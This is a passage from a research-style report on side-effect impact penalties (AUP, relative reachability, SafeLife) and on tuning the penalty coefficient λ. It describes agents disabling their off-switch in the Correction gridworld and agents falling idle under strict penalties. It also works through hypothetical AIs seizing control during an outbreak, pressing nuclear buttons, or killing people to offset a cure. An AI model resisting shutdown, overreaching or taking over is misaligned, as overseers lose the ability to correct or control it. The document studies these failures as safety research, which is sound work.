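| Correction | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Passes | Passes | Passes |
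| Interference | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In Correction, the one-step agent left its off-switch alone only when λ was above 1. At those values it never reached the goal in Options, Damage or Interference, so no single λ gave the best outcome in all five environments.

The agent disables the switch because of the one-step comparison. As in the earlier off-switch example, disabling the switch now changes the agent's prospects by only about 0.4%, which gives a penalty of about 0.003 at the default λ. The agent can then walk to the goal and collect most of the remaining 0.33 of its reward.

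Raising λ above 1 hardly changes the penalty for disabling the switch, but it gives the goal itself a negative score, which leaves the agent with no reason to stay on. If the agent found something else to do that had a positive score, it would go back to disabling the switch. A λ of 1.1 only makes the agent idle, but a designer who looked only at Correction might conclude that it makes the agent accept shutdown.

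The planning agent looks further ahead. It compares taking an action and then doing nothing until step 9 with doing nothing throughout. If it does nothing throughout, it is off from step 2 and can achieve nothing, but if it disables the switch, it can still achieve almost everything. If SCALE stays as it was, disabling the switch now has a penalty of roughly λ, and ending the episode at the goal adds roughly another λ. With λ at 0.67, the penalties total about 1.34, which exceeds the reward of 1, so the agent accepts shutdown.

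By this estimate, the planning agent accepts shutdown at any λ above about 0.5 and still reaches the goal in the other environments at any λ up to just under 1. So changing the comparison creates a range of λ where the agent does both, which the one-step agent didn't have. The number of steps the agent looked ahead didn't affect the results, as long as it was enough to see the relevant events. But the planning agent needs an accurate simulator to look ahead. In the first version of their paper, Turner and colleagues said it wasn't clear how an agent without one could account for delayed effects.

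Other versions of the planning agent also failed at a λ of 0.67 because of how they measured impact. One compared the world with its starting state, so the pallet's ordinary movement in Interference increased the agent's penalty, and the agent blocked the pallet. Another counted only reductions in its ability to earn auxiliary rewards, so it received no penalty for disabling its off-switch, and it did so.

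### Tuning against a score the agent can't see

Turner and colleagues used the same default λ in all five environments. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) chose a separate coefficient for each combination of penalty and environment. Their main measure, relative reachability, is the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with the baseline. They also tested AUP's measure and unreachability, a simpler measure that considers only how hard it would be to return to the baseline state.

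The search covered eight coefficients for each combination: 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the search selected the coefficient with the best average performance over the last 100. The task reward was 50, so the equivalent range for a reward of 1, as in the AUP study, is 0.002 to 6.

The researchers picked the agent's coefficient using a performance function that deducts points for side effects, which the agent can't see it doing. Leike and colleagues had introduced the function to record how well the agent does the task and whether it does so safely. In the crate environment, for example, the function deducts 5 points if the crate ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner.

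A real designer couldn't tune λ this way. If she had a function that scored every side effect, she could add it to the reward and wouldn't need an impact penalty. She might tune λ on a few side effects she knows about and hope it also works for the ones she hasn't thought of. These experiments don't test whether it would, because each coefficient was chosen and scored in the same environment. The results also cover each penalty only at its best coefficient, so we can't tell how many of the other seven would have worked.

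The method is still a fair way to compare impact measures, because it gives each one its best chance. In the crate environment, relative reachability and AUP's measure both came close to the best possible score, while unreachability failed at every coefficient. The agent can't exactly undo a push in either direction, because even when it can push the crate back, it ends up on the crate's other side. Unreachability therefore gives any push the maximum penalty. The route that leaves the crate in the corner is shorter than the safe route and has no more measured impact, so no λ can make the agent prefer the safe one.

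Krakovna and colleagues also ran an off-switch test, and the outcome again depended on the design of the measure. With an inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when relative reachability or AUP penalized only losses, and left it alone when the measure penalized changes in both directions.

### What the gridworlds leave out

Krakovna and colleagues use two examples to explain how a coefficient should separate intended effects from side effects. An agent crossing a room gains a little time by walking through a vase, while an agent making an omelette can't get its reward without breaking eggs. With the right coefficient, the penalty is bigger than the small gain from breaking the vase but smaller than the large gain from breaking the eggs.

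This works when side effects bring small gains, as they do in Options, but the overreaching plan in a high-stakes task may bring a large one. In the Options numbers above, the adequate plan has a utility and an impact of about 1, and the side effect adds 0.05 of impact. If pushing the crate into the corner also raised the task reward by more than 5%, no λ would make the agent take the detour. In the outbreak example, the takeover raised the task score by 50%, and a usable range of λ existed only because the takeover also had ten times the impact of containment. None of the five gridworlds has a plan that is both much more harmful and much better at the task.

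Offset most resembles the outbreak, since doing nothing leads to a loss that the agent is supposed to prevent. But the agent can rescue the vase in two moves, and a more drastic rescue wouldn't earn a bigger reward. In Correction, the task conflicts with safety, but the right behaviour is to give up the task. A health ministry needs an AI that carries out the task and also accepts being switched off, and Correction can't test for both at once.

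Penalizing gains as well as losses, the remedy for Correction, may also make large tasks harder. Krakovna and colleagues warn that it can hinder desirable changes more than penalizing losses alone would. In the outbreak example, it would increase the measured impact of containment and so lower the upper bound on λ, though the gridworlds are too small to show by how much.

Researchers have since tested impact penalties in SafeLife, a set of larger environments built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) found that a penalty simpler than AUP almost always made agents worse at their task. But *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, reports that AUP still avoided many side effects with a single random auxiliary goal.

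## How sensitive were SafeLife agents to the coefficient?

SafeLife levels are randomly generated and contain many possible side effects, whereas a gridworld level has one. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0* and trained agents with a very simple impact penalty at several values of λ. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later did the same with AUP. In both experiments, agents became idle at values of λ not far above the best one, though this seems to be partly because of how they learned.

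### The game and its side-effect score

In Conway's Game of Life, every cell of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies unless two or three of its neighbours are alive. One changed cell can therefore destroy a whole pattern or set off growth far away.

A SafeLife agent moves around such a grid and can create or remove a live cell next to it. It earns 3 points for each live cell it adds to a blue goal area in creation tasks, and 1 point for each red cell it clears in removal tasks. Reaching the exit earns 1 more point. Some levels have spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

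Green patterns often stand in the agent's way but don't affect its reward. A separate score, which the agent never sees during training, measures how much it disturbs them. After the agent finishes, the program runs the level for another 1,000 steps and compares the green cells with those in a copy of the level where the agent never acted. The score is 0 if the agent disturbed nothing and 1 if it destroyed every green cell. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh give an example where one badly placed live cell destroys a pattern on a level with seven green cells, for a score of 4/7.

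### A penalty on every changed cell

Wainwright and Eckersley subtracted λ points whenever a cell changed from its starting state and gave them back if the cell returned to that state. This penalty is easy to compute, but Partnership on AI, the non-profit that released the game, wrote, "This is not a good way to measure side effects!" The penalty rose slowly to its full value during training. Each agent then played 100 fixed levels ten times. The table shows the share of the task each agent completed, then the share of green patterns it disturbed.

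| λ | Creation | Removal | Creation with spawners | Removal with spawners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% / 35% | 76% / 27% | 48% / 27% | 76% / 28% |
| 0.5 | 48% / 33% | 70% / 21% | 39% / 22% | 70% / 23% |
| 1 | 42% / 21% | 70% / 19% | 29% / 23% | 29% / 10% |
| 1.5 | 26% / 13% | 49% / 12% | 3% / 7% | 1% / 1% |
| 2 | 27% / 13% | 53% / 10% | – | – |

Wainwright and Eckersley thought a λ of 1 gave a good trade-off on the levels without spawners. It reduced side effects by 40% in creation and 30% in removal, and the agents completed only slightly less of their tasks. The agents still disturbed about a fifth of the green patterns, a result the paper calls quite poor.

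In the creation task, tripling λ from 0.5 to 1.5 took the penalty from making almost no difference to preventing much of the work. At 1.5, the agent completed over a third less than at 1, and its episodes averaged 980 steps out of a maximum of about 1,000, so it rarely reached the exit.

Whether λ = 1 is really the best value depends on how much a designer cares about side effects. Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* benchmark, which came later, combines the results into one score:

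score = 75 × (share of reward) + 25 × (1 − steps/1000) − 200 × (side effects)

An idle agent scores 0 and a perfect one nearly 100. Applied to the 2019 averages, this formula gives removal without spawners a score of 26 with no penalty, 36 at a λ of 1 and 24 at 1.5. Creation without spawners scores −21, −5 and −6 at the same settings. So 1 is the best tested value for both tasks, but the creation agent does worse than an idle one at every tested λ. If side effects counted half as much, all the creation scores would be positive and 1 would still be the best.

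With spawners, the removal agent scores 23 with no penalty, 7 at a λ of 0.5 and 2 at a λ of 1, so the best coefficient here is zero. The penalty compares the level with its starting state, so the agent loses points for yellow cells that the spawners produce and has a reason to destroy them. At 0.5, the agent still cleared 70% of the red cells, but its average episode grew from 131 steps to 988. Although the penalty protected a few green cells, the agent's disturbance of the yellow patterns rose to 91% from 9%, which is about what the measure registers when the agent touches nothing.

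Even mild penalties sharply reduced success at navigation, a task in which the agent only has to reach the exit. It succeeded in 64% of attempts without a penalty, 6.7% with λ at 0.1, and 3.4% with λ at 0.2, while the disturbance of green patterns rose from 62% to 65% and then 75%. The size of the penalty relative to the reward may explain some of the drop. The whole task is worth 1 point, so at a λ of 0.1 the penalty for ten changed cells cancels that out, and these levels are full of patterns that change by themselves. The agent also had no memory and easily got caught in loops, so it was a weak navigator even without a penalty.

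### Exempting the cells that belong to the task

Wainwright and Eckersley exempted the cells that made up the agent's task from the penalty. Without this exemption, at a λ of 1, the agent would gain 1 point and lose 1 point for each red cell it cleared, so it would have no reason to clear any.

They explain in a note that penalizing the task's cells would be equivalent to reducing the reward for them, so the best policy should stay the same if the designer rescales the reward or the penalty to compensate. For example, if every changed cell is penalized at a λ of 0.5, clearing a red cell earns a net 0.5 points and disturbing a green cell loses 0.5. The gain and the loss are equal in size, as they are at a λ of 1 when the task's cells are exempt.

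But this only works while λ is smaller than the reward for a task cell. In removal tasks, any coefficient used with the exemption, however high, corresponds to one between 0 and 1 without it. A usable range of 0.5 to 2 would become about 0.33 to 0.67, which reduces the ratio between its bounds from 4 to 2.

Because of the exemption, an agent that changed only its task cells on a level without spawners would have no penalty, so this plan would beat doing nothing at any λ. Careful play seems possible, since Partnership on AI reports that people with some practice score in the low to mid 90s on its benchmark. The agents that were idle at a λ of 1.5 probably never learned to work carefully enough, and doing little was the best way they had found to avoid the penalty. Their idleness therefore probably doesn't mark the upper bound of the usable range.

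SafeLife marks the task's cells by colour, which makes them easy to exempt. The health ministry has no equivalent marking, because nobody can say in advance exactly which of the changes caused by containment belong to the task. If the ministry exempted everything to do with medical supplies, for instance, the AI could seize all of them without a penalty.

### AUP with a rising coefficient

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner and colleagues gave the agent a single auxiliary goal. They let it move at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. They used another million steps to learn how well the agent could pursue this goal, then trained a new agent on the actual task for 3.9 million steps, subtracting the AUP penalty from its reward. During this last stage, the penalty's coefficient,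 λ, increased linearly from 0.001 to a final value, which was 0.1 by default.

On an easy creation task with no spawners, the default setting (a final λ of 0.1) gave 98% of the unpenalized agent's return with just over half of its side effects. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving entirely at 1 and 5. The sweep included no final value below 0.1, so it gives a rough idea of when λ is too high but doesn't show when it is too low.

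Turner and colleagues raised λ gradually because an agent that faces a large penalty too early can learn to do nothing before it learns that the task earns reward. At the start of training, the agent acts almost at random, so it collects little reward and most of its actions bring a penalty, whereas doing nothing never does.

Suppose an untrained agent earns 3 points in 100 moves and changes its expected auxiliary reward by 0.5 on each move. At a λ of 0.1, its penalties total 5, leaving it with −2 points, so it would do better by standing still. At a λ of 0.001, they total only 0.05. Once the agent has learned to earn 30 points in 100 moves, a λ of 0.1 still leaves it with 25. The penalties cancel out the points at a λ of 0.06 for the untrained agent and 0.6 for the trained one.

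The same effect makes the sweep harder to interpret. All the runs had the same length, so λ rose faster in runs with a higher final value. It reached 0.1 only at the end of training when the final value was 0.1, but after about 390,000 steps when it was 1 and about 77,000 when it was 5. (The paper gives the sweep's starting value as both 0.001 and 0.01, which hardly changes these figures.) An agent with no penalty needed about 2 million steps to learn the task. The agents that stopped moving may have done so because λ was too high for any plan to be worthwhile, or because they were penalized before they had found a worthwhile plan. Raising λ more slowly to the same final values would help distinguish these explanations.

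Luck also affected the results. In a separate comparison on the same task, at the same default setting, the AUP agent had 28% of the unpenalized agent's side effects rather than just over half. The two experiments used different numbers of runs and may have averaged their results differently, which could explain part of the gap, but Turner and colleagues also report that performance seemed to depend on which random levels an agent trained on. A designer who tried each λ on only a few levels could mistake the effect of the levels for an effect of the coefficient.

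### One setting on four tasks

A designer usually has to choose λ before seeing how the agent behaves on its real task. Turner and colleagues came closer to this situation than the gridworld studies did, because they tuned their settings only on the easy creation task and then used them on three others. The table compares the AUP agent with one that had no penalty.

| Task | Side effects | Reward |
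|---|---|---|
| Easy creation (used for tuning) | 28% | Higher |
| Creation with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Creation with more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Easy removal | About 75% | About the same |

The setting never made the agent idle on a new task, and it always reduced side effects, but the reduction ranged from 72% on the task used for tuning to about 25% on removal. On the levels with more green patterns, the agent also took longer, about 780 steps per episode compared with 472 for the unpenalized agent.

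The result in removal may have been weak because the red cells are mixed in with green ones, so the agent has to work right beside the patterns it should leave alone. A λ of 0.1 may have been too low for this. Turner and colleagues also tested the changed-cell penalty, which prevented far more side effects in removal. Safer behaviour was therefore possible on these levels, though the agent with that penalty earned less reward.

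The changed-cell penalty transferred badly. Turner and colleagues used it at a λ of 1, the value that had worked best in 2019. On the three tasks without spawners, the agent trained with this penalty kept side effects low but earned less reward than AUP. With spawners, it wandered and usually earned nothing. How well a coefficient transfers to a new task therefore depends on the impact measure as well as on the coefficient's value.

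The AUP result is encouraging, but the new tasks weren't very different. All four tasks had the same rules and actions, and the agent for the spawner levels practised first on the easy creation task. Turner and colleagues also tested each agent on the eight levels it had trained on, and side effects tended to increase when they trained agents on more levels. As in the gridworlds, a side effect can only save the agent some time or effort, so none of the tasks tests whether a λ tuned on small jobs would still restrain an agent that could gain a lot by overreaching.

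Surprisingly, an agent with a penalty earned 111% of the reward of an agent without one. If both had found the best policy for their own score, the penalized agent could at most have matched the other's task reward. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty helped the agent learn, perhaps by guiding it towards useful behaviour early on. So in these experiments, λ affected how well the agent learned as well as which plans it preferred.

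### Why the values of λ can't be compared

The AUP agents became idle above a λ of 1 in the gridworlds and somewhere above 0.5 in SafeLife. These thresholds are in different units because the gridworld formula divides the penalty by SCALE, while the SafeLife formula averages the changes over the auxiliary goals.

Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 on every step. At SafeLife's discount factor of 0.97, the discounted sum of those rewards is about 33. With a λ of 0.1, an action that eliminated all of this future reward would have a penalty of about 3.3, which is more than the reward for a blue cell. The gridworld formula would divide the change by 33 first, leaving a penalty of 0.1. In this case, a SafeLife λ of 0.1 is as strict as a gridworld λ of 3.3. A different auxiliary reward would change the conversion.

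In another version of the SafeLife agent, the auxiliary reward was a random weighting of what the agent saw, without the neural network. The paper lists this version's λ as 0.001, a hundredth of the default's final value. The agent still cut side effects by 48% on creation with spawners, but made no difference to them in easy removal.

The task rewards also differ, since a gridworld agent earns 1 for its whole task and a SafeLife agent earns 3 for one blue cell. The λ of 1 that worked best for the changed-cell penalty is in another unit, points per changed cell. Overman and Bayati restate AUP with the SCALE term in their 2026 paper, so a λ taken from the SafeLife study would produce a different degree of caution in their formula.

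### Later sweeps

Researchers have extended the sweep for simple penalties but have added little evidence about AUP's λ in SafeLife. Turner's 2022 dissertation reprints the λ sweep with the same four values. Burden and colleagues ran a large SafeLife study, but they varied training length and level difficulty rather than the coefficient.

In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) compared their method, SARL, with a baseline that used a simple impact penalty with a coefficient of 0.3 on four tasks. The baseline agent kept up with SARL reasonably well on three of them. On the other, removal in changing environments, it caused few side effects because it did very little, and it failed the task. SARL trains a second agent only to avoid side effects and penalizes the main agent for choosing differently from it. SARL did better on the task the baseline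 failed, but it also has a coefficient, and Miret and colleagues say that both methods' results depended strongly on these settings. They recommend that researchers map the whole trade-off between performance and safety instead of reporting one chosen value.

The most detailed later sweeps are in *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, a report on the website of Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine-learning experiments. The report covers the three tasks in the public SafeLife benchmark, which Wainwright (2020) announced that October in *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard*. On the creation task with spawners, agents could get a moderately high reward or few side effects, but never both. Every agent in the sweep had a negative benchmark score, which is worse than an agent would have scored by doing nothing.

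In navigation, higher penalties tended to reduce side effects, unlike in 2019, but the damage remained substantial. The agent did not reliably learn at any coefficient to walk through the yellow patterns, which soon recover, instead of the fragile green ones.

The removal task with spawners had a sharp threshold. When λ was small, its exact value hardly affected reward or safety. Above about 0.35, the agent's performance dropped quickly, and at slightly higher values its side effects fell almost to zero because it had stopped attempting the task. Weights & Biases found "no intermediate sweet spot", since safety improved only after performance had fallen, and between those points both were poor. The threshold was also lower than in 2019, when the agent still cleared 70% of the red cells at a λ of 0.5, so a coefficient that worked in those experiments would have failed in these.

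This resembles the case in which containment lies below the stretched string and the AI goes straight from a takeover to doing nothing as λ rises. People's high scores suggest that good plans exist on these levels, but no coefficient in the sweep led an agent to one. Perhaps no λ makes such a plan the best choice under this penalty, which also counts the yellow cells that spawners produce. Or the agents may not have been skilled enough to find one at any λ. A sweep over coefficients can't distinguish between these explanations.

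## Does the usable range shrink as the stakes rise?

The gridworld and SafeLife agents lost only reward when they failed, so those experiments can't show how the usable range of λ changes when failure would be a disaster. The range seems likely to shrink, because an AI must have a large impact to avert a disaster, and a penalty strict enough to prevent a takeover may also prevent the AI from having that impact.

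This expectation combines four claims: high-stakes tasks need more impact, success at them is worth more, one fixed λ has to work for both small and large tasks, and mistakes in setting λ have worse consequences. These claims have quite different effects on the usable range. "Stakes" here means how much is lost if the task fails, which is separate from the impact the task requires. For example, repainting every car in a country would require a lot of impact, but little would be lost if the AI failed.

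The closest published version of the argument is Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that there may be "no safe range" for the coefficient, because even the news that an AI had done something might influence economic policy, philosophy and the future development of AI. Lindner and colleagues repeat the warning that the useful range can be very small. But neither paper ties the size of the range to the stakes or calculates it. The calculations below apply the bounds L and U to the outbreak example, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates of any real outbreak.

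### When the task needs more impact

In the three-plan example, containment has a utility of 1, while the takeover has a utility of 1.5 and an impact of 100. The table keeps those numbers fixed and raises the impact that containment needs. The last column adds the option of seizing only the phone network, with a utility of 1.4 and an impact of 40.

| Impact of containment | Upper bound U | Lower bound L | U/L | U/L with the phone-network plan |
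|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0051 | 198 | 97.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.0056 | 18 | 7.5 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.0067 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | No range |
| 66.7 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 1 | No range |

So the range shrinks, and it closes when containment needs an impact of about 67. At that point, containment and the takeover yield the same utility per unit of impact. Most of the shrinkage comes from the upper bound, U, which falls to a fiftieth of its original value as containment's impact rises from 1 to 50, while the lower bound, L, only doubles. If the designer leaves λ at 0.05, the AI contains the outbreak when doing so takes 10 units of impact but does nothing when it takes 25.

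With the phone-network plan included, the usable range disappears when containment needs an impact of about 29. If containment needs 50, seizing the phones scores higher on the task and has less impact, so no λ or hard limit would make the AI choose containment over it.

The table assumes that the takeover's impact stays at 100 however bad the outbreak gets, which may be too pessimistic. If a worse outbreak made both plans more disruptive in the same proportion, the ratio would stay at 18. If it added the same amount to both, as the chaotic weather did earlier, the ratio would fall, but less steeply than in the table. The news coverage that Armstrong and Levinstein describe would have this effect, since an AI that ended an epidemic would be famous whichever plan it used. The ratio falls only if the adequate plan's impact grows by a larger proportion than the overreaching plan's.

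An example in *SafeLife 1.0* shows how higher stakes can raise the measured impact of ordinary behaviour. An agent that uses a stepwise inaction baseline while driving a car may conclude that the least disruptive action is to take its hands off the wheel and cause an accident. Wainwright and Eckersley warn that this baseline may lead agents to favour inaction "precisely when safety demands that they act".

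Suppose, for simplicity, that the whole trip is one choice. The agent earns 1 point for arriving, and the measure counts 10 units of impact for each person who is alive because the vehicle didn't crash. With one person on board, the agent keeps steering as long as λ is below 0.1. With 50 people on a coach, steering has an impact of 500, so the agent keeps steering only if λ is below 0.002. At a λ of 0.05, it would drive the car safely but let go of the coach's wheel.

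If the reward also grew with the number of lives, from 1 point to 50, the bound for the coach would go back up to 0.1. The problem arises because the measured impact grows with the number of lives and the reward doesn't.

### Large good changes and large bad ones

The debate about whether a low-impact AI could ever do enough mostly concerns tasks far bigger than handling an outbreak. The article *Pivotal act* on Arbital, a reference site that covered AI alignment, defines such an act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Preventing anyone from building an AI that destroys the world would qualify.

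Yudkowsky doubts that any such act is also modest. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes his claim that nobody has named a "pivotal weak act", meaning one that is weak enough for an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do safely, but powerful enough to stop any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. It must also be something people couldn't just do now without the AGI. The claim comes from his essay *AGI Ruin*, which asks only for an AI that doesn't kill everyone, even if its values are imperfect. He thinks present techniques are not on course to achieve even that.

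Yudkowsky's claim is about how powerful the AI has to be, so it doesn't translate directly into a value of λ. But it suggests two ways the usable range could narrow. A task that changes the course of the world has an impact closer to that of a takeover. And an AI capable of the task probably has many more overreaching plans to choose from, such as seizing the phone network, and some of those plans may offer a lot of utility for little extra impact.

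In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, Turner quotes a related objection from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Christiano wants AI systems to help people negotiate, enforce agreements about dangerous technology and improve their institutions as the world changes faster and faster. He asks in what sense the terrible outcomes would involve more impact than the intended ones. If they would not, containment and the takeover have about the same impact, and no λ can make the AI prefer containment when the takeover has a higher utility.

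Christiano thinks low impact would be useful in a different situation, where people can build an AI that would transform the world but have all decided not to, and mainly fear doing it by accident. He considers that situation unlikely.

*Low impact*, another Arbital article, describes an extreme case. An AI that helps to save the world changes the future of many galaxies, and this permitted consequence could push the impact measure to its maximum. Suppose that maximum is 100 and both containment and the takeover reach it. The penalty is then the same for both, so the AI takes over if λ is below 0.015 and does nothing if λ is above that.

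Removing the maximum can cause the opposite problem. The article notes that the penalty must not grow faster than the probability of a scenario shrinks, or the AI will spend all its effort reducing tiny chances of vast impacts. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of an impact of a billion adds 1,000 units to a plan's expected impact. If containment carried such a chance and inaction didn't, U would fall from 0.1 to about 0.001. A large operation that affects hospitals, borders and supply chains has many more of these remote possibilities than a small one.

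A bigger rescue also leaves more for the AI to undo. When an AI cures cancer, the death rate falls, and *Low impact* warns that the AI might kill a corresponding number of people to bring it back up. Suppose the cure alone has an impact of 50, and the killings reduce this to 20 without affecting the task score. The plan that includes the killings then scores 30λ more than the cure alone, so it wins at every positive λ, and its lead grows as λ rises.

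Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has argued that an impact measure can't be useful if it takes no account of human values. Krakovna told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI alignment research, that she pretty much agrees. She discussed an example, which she attributes to Armstrong, that makes the same point as the chemical plant. If a robot knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool, the spill matters only if it was some special kind of water.

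Krakovna doesn't see this as a reason to give up on impact measures. She suggests building human preferences into them, for example by giving more weight to some of the options an action removes. If this made the takeover count for more and the campaign for less, the usable range would widen. She regards low impact as a minimal kind of value alignment, which could prevent catastrophes even if the AI didn't do exactly what people wanted. But she isn't certain that learning enough about human preferences to build the measure would be easier than learning human values in general. She also thinks people might find a reward function easier to interpret if it had a separate part for impact.

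If a measure counted only side effects, careful containment would score near zero however serious the outbreak, and U would be very high. *Low impact* explores doing this by listing permitted consequences, such as people noticing that they feel healthier. As with the exemption for task cells in SafeLife, the difficulty is knowing what to exempt in the real world. An AI told to paint cars pink could use self-replicating machines as paint, and if the designer exempted everything that followed from the cars being pink, she would exempt the machines' spread too. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Low impact* would worry much less if there were a simple concept of everything an AGI shouldn't do that an AI could easily learn and that "left enough space to include pivotal acts".

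Another option is to divide the work. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues that it would be safer for many groups to bring about a pivotal outcome together than for a single laboratory to plan to do it alone. That argument is about how laboratories and militaries would react to one another, but dividing a task can also widen the usable range of λ. Suppose containment needs 50 units of impact, and ten AIs each handle one district using 5 units. If success in its own district is worth 1 to each AI and a takeover is still worth 1.5 at an impact of 100, the ratio for each AI is 38 instead of 2.

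Not every task divides so neatly, and dividing a task doesn't reduce the total change. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that, under their approach, a series of low-impact AIs could together have a large impact that none of them had individually. Ten well-behaved AIs could contain an outbreak this way, but other groups could do damage the same way without any one AI incurring a large penalty.

### When success is worth more

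Higher stakes alone don't shrink the usable range. If the next outbreak threatens ten times as many people and the designer multiplies every utility by ten, both bounds rise tenfold, as they would with a change of units, so their ratio is still 18.

This makes sense if utility reflects the chance of success. Suppose containment works 90% of the time, the takeover works 99.9% of the time, and doing nothing always fails. If success is worth S, the utilities are 0.9S and 0.999S. S cancels out of U/L, which is about 82 whether the AI is saving a village or a continent. The range is wide because containment already works well, so the takeover adds little.

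But the AI may value each further reduction in risk more highly than that. Suppose its score counts "nines", so that a 10% chance of failure scores 1, a 1% chance scores 2 and a 0.1% chance scores 3. Containment then scores 1 and the takeover scores 3, so U/L is only 4.5. If containment's impact rises from 10 to 50, U/L falls to about 9 when utility is proportional to the chance of success, but no usable range remains with the "nines" score.

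A designer might create a score like this by telling the AI to be as certain as possible of success, which is understandable in an emergency. *Low impact* uses the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep overfilling a cauldron, perhaps to be as certain as possible that it is full. The first few buckets provide nearly all the benefit, but if each tiny gain in certainty has a high value, there is always a reason to bring another. So high stakes become a problem for λ when they lead the designer to reward extreme reliability, but not when she just multiplies the value of success.

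The range can also widen as the stakes rise. Suppose the AI's score gives much more credit for preventing the epidemic but the same credit as before for ending it slightly faster. Containment might then be worth 10 and the takeover 10.5, which gives a ratio of 180. The case for using an impact penalty in a crisis is strongest when the AI can do the task almost as well by acceptable means and the score reflects this.

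Naiff and Goel suggest that an AI shouldn't take actions that have a high impact and a low or very uncertain value, such as restraining a person who it thinks might commit a crime. They compare the trade-off between impact and value to the one investors make between risk and return. A vaccination campaign during an epidemic has both a high impact and a high value, so an impact penalty needn't prevent it.

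A better score for the task would help even more. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* describes a scenario in which the AI's utility function already roughly matches what people would value on reflection, and the penalty guards against mistakes. If the score included even part of the harm from a takeover, the takeover might be worth 0.8 instead of 1.5. Containment would then beat it at any λ, and the designer would only have to keep λ below U. The usable range of λ is narrowest when the score ignores the harm from overreaching, which is also when the penalty is most needed.

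### When one coefficient has to serve every task

Raising the stakes doesn't change the ratio, but it shifts the whole range, which matters if λ stays the same. At a λ of 0.05, the AI contains the original outbreak. If every utility is ten times higher and λ is still 0.05, containment scores 9.5 and the takeover scores 10, so the AI takes over.

One λ can serve both tasks only if their ranges overlap. The range is 0.0056 to 0.1 for the original outbreak and 0.056 to 1 for an outbreak with ten times the stakes, so any λ between 0.056 and 0.1 works for both. With twenty times the stakes, the range starts at about 0.11, so the ranges don't overlap, and any λ that restrains the AI in the major outbreak leaves it idle in the minor one. In general, a fixed λ can cover tasks that differ only in their stakes as long as the highest stakes are less than U/L times the lowest, which is 18 times in this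 example.

A single AI's tasks could easily differ by more than that. Stopping an epidemic might be millions of times more valuable than tidying a ward. Larger tasks often need more impact too, which reduces the overlap further. If the outbreak with ten times the stakes also needs 25 units of impact to contain, its range is 0.067 to 0.4, and the overlap with the original range is 0.067 to 0.1. If it needs 50 units, the ranges no longer overlap.

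Designers could address this by setting λ separately for each task, or by rescaling the rewards so that success at any task is worth 1. Armstrong and Levinstein's upper limit on the task score has a similar effect. But someone has to know the kind of task before the AI starts. Rescaling also removes information that the AI may need, because an AI that can save either a village or a country would value both at 1.

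It isn't obvious whether to raise or lower λ in an emergency. If containment needs five times the impact and the utilities stay the same, the upper bound falls from 0.1 to 0.02, so the designer may have to lower λ to get the AI to act. If every utility is also five times higher, the upper bound returns to 0.1, but the lower bound rises to 0.05, nine times its original value. In that case, a ministry that relaxed the penalty because the situation was serious would make a takeover more likely.

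Armstrong gives an example in which the right degree of caution depends on a fact the designer can't know in advance. An AI finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons. It should press the button if that would cancel a launch, but not if it would start one. Armstrong was writing about how pessimistic to make an AI in general, but the same difficulty applies to choosing λ.

Suppose pressing either button would improve the AI's task score by 0.5 and have an impact of 100. The impacts are equal because a world with a nuclear war is equally far from a world without one, whichever is the baseline. If λ is below 0.005, the AI would press the button that cancels a launch but also the one that starts it, and if λ is above 0.005, it would press neither. No λ works for both buttons, even if the designer knows all these numbers exactly. To get both right, she would have to change the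 AI's score or its impact measure to distinguish starting a war from preventing one.

### When mistakes cost more

The designer needs a wider range when mistakes would be more serious, even though L and U stay the same. Suppose her estimates of both bounds could each be too high or too low by a factor of k. The true lower bound could be as high as k × L, and the true upper bound could be as low as U / k. A λ that works in every case exists only if k × L is less than U / k, which means U/L must be greater than k².

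The designer can tolerate errors of up to a factor of 4.2 in each bound when the ratio is 18, about 2.4 when it is 6, and only about 1.4 when it is 2. It is very unlikely that anyone could estimate the impact of a plan that has never been carried out, such as an AI's takeover, to within 40%.

Higher stakes raise k because the designer wants to be surer of her estimates. Suppose she is 90% sure that each is right to within a factor of 2, and that the logarithms of the errors follow a normal distribution. To be 99.9% sure, she has to allow for a factor of 4, which raises the ratio she needs from 4 to 16. If containment has an impact of 25, the actual ratio is 6, which is enough for 90% confidence in each bound but not for 99.9%. The range stays the same as the stakes rise, but she can no longer be confident of choosing a λ inside it.

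The designer could also lose a safe option that she has in ordinary tasks, which is to set λ too high. If a cleaning robot stands still because of this, the floor stays dirty for a day, so a designer who isn't sure about the upper bound can set λ well above her estimate of the lower one and see whether the robot does anything. During an outbreak, people die if the AI is idle, so she has to get both bounds right. But if human health workers can contain the outbreak reasonably well by themselves, an idle AI is only a disappointment, and she can still err on the side of caution.

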